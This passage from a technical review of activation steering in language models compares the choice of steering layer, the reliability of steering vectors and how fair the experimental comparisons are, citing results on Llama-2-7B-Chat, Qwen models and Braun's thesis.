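log *p*(desired answer) − log *p*(other answer)

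They added a vector at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line to the results. The slope of that line is the "steerability" of the question at that layer. It is positive if the vector pushes the model in the intended direction.

The best fixed layer was often 11 or 13 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 21 or 31 of 40 in Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Picking the best layer separately for each question raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen. The layers picked this way were on average 3.8 layers away from the fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 in Qwen.

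To avoid trying every layer on each new question, Gadgil and colleagues trained a small network to predict the best layer from the question's text. With the standard steering vector, a difference between averages, choosing layers this way raised steerability by 19% in Llama and 12% in Qwen. That is far below what a perfect choice would give, but better than the best fixed layer.

Unlike in the emotion results, steering at more layers sometimes worked less well. Using the two highest-ranked layers instead of one raised Llama's steerability from 1.50 to 1.75 with the standard vectors, but lowered it from 2.36 to 1.19 with vectors that another network calculated for each question.

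The multiple-choice format makes a fixed vector at *h* look useless. The vector adds the same shift to the logits on every question, so if "A" is the desired answer half the time, it helps on half the questions and hurts equally on the other half, and the average steerability is zero. This result doesn't show whether such a vector could make free text more joyful or less toxic, where the same words are useful in many contexts.

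Gadgil and colleagues also built a four-token model to prove that the best layer can depend on the input. The second layer's output is used directly in the multiplication that produces the logits, so it corresponds to *h*. For one token, steering at the first layer raises a behaviour score from 1 to 3, while steering at the second lowers it to 0. For another, steering at the first layer lowers the score from 1 to 0, while steering at the second raises it to 6.

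They remark that the second layer would always be best if the behaviour were a linear function of the logits. This isn't true in general, because steering vectors at different layers can have different lengths. Suppose the first layer holds one number *s*, the second holds max(0, *s*), and the behaviour score equals the second layer's value. If desired examples have *s* = 1 and undesired ones have *s* = −9, the steering vector, which is the difference between their averages, is 10 at the first layer but only 1 at the second. For an input with *s* = 1, steering at the first layer gives a score of 11 and steering at the second gives 2. A longer vector at the second layer would make the scores equal.

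### Steering is unreliable at any layer

Intervening at an earlier layer doesn't always work either, so a weak result at the last layer should be compared with what earlier layers achieve. Even at the best fixed layer, the standard vectors of Gadgil and colleagues had a positive effect on only 75% of questions in Llama and 83% in Qwen. In the newer and larger Qwen3-32B, they had a positive effect on 52%, barely above the 50% for a vector that helps and harms equally often. Choosing the layer for each question raised Qwen3-32B's figure to 78%.

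On open-ended answers, the measure was the difference in total log-probability between a good and a bad response. For safety in Llama, intervening at a fixed layer had a positive effect on 48% of prompts, compared with 56% for intervening at a predicted layer.

Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for the cause in the examples used to make the vectors. The thesis covers 36 multiple-choice datasets and Llama 2-7B-Chat. It identifies two geometric properties that predict how reliably a behaviour can be steered:

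- **Agreement between examples.** Each pair of a desired and an undesired answer gives a difference between two hidden states. Steering is more reliable when these differences point in similar directions.
- **Separation along the vector.** Steering is more reliable when the desired and undesired examples are far apart along the steering direction, compared with the spread within each group.

If two pairs have differences (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), their average difference is (1, 0). The average is also (1, 0) if the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3). It is close to both differences in the first case but points 72 degrees away from each in the second. An experimenter who sees only the average can't tell the two cases apart.

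Braun also made vectors from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, these vectors pointed in different directions but performed similarly well, and they tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. This suggests that failures depend less on the wording of the examples than on the behaviour itself, which a single direction may approximate badly.

Moving the intervention to *h* doesn't solve this problem, because the relation between a behaviour and the words that express it isn't linear, even though the path from *h* to the logits is exactly linear. For example, an honest answer may be "Yes" to one question and "No" to the next.

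### How fair are the comparisons?

The experiments differ in where their last intervention takes place, how they set the strength and what they count as success.

| Study | Latest place the vector entered | Strengths | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | After the last block, before normalization | Two, relative to the length of the stream | Emotion in up to 80 tokens |
| *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* | Just before or after the last block, before normalization | A wide range at each layer | Next-token probabilities, plus a judge's verdict on sampled text |
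| Gadgil and colleagues | Last layer in the sweep, before normalization | Seven, summarized as a slope | Probabilities of two answer letters, plus some longer answers |
| Heidari and colleagues | At least one block before the end | Up to ten at each layer | Judge's score for up to 2,048 tokens |

None of them adds the vector after the final normalization. This may matter little for a short vector, but a long one has very different effects before and after the normalization, so adding a long vector at the last layer can't replace a test of *h*.

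Two experiments from earlier sections come closer to a fair comparison. Sinii and colleagues found that, with sampling, a vector added at the next-to-last block worked better than one added at the last layer. They trained each vector for the location where it was added, so weak directions and badly chosen strengths are less of a concern, but they too added the last-layer vector before the normalization rather than to *h* itself. Goyal and colleagues compared interventions at earlier layers with LM-Steer, which does change *h*. The earlier interventions reduced toxicity more but made GPT-2's output much less coherent.

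None of these sweeps compares layers at equal side effects. An experimenter could tune one vector for each layer and one for *h* until each causes the same KL divergence from the unmodified model on the same texts, then generate long responses and see which vector changes the intended behaviour most. With the exact formula, this calibration takes little compute at *h*, while every earlier layer needs a new run through the remaining blocks for each strength.
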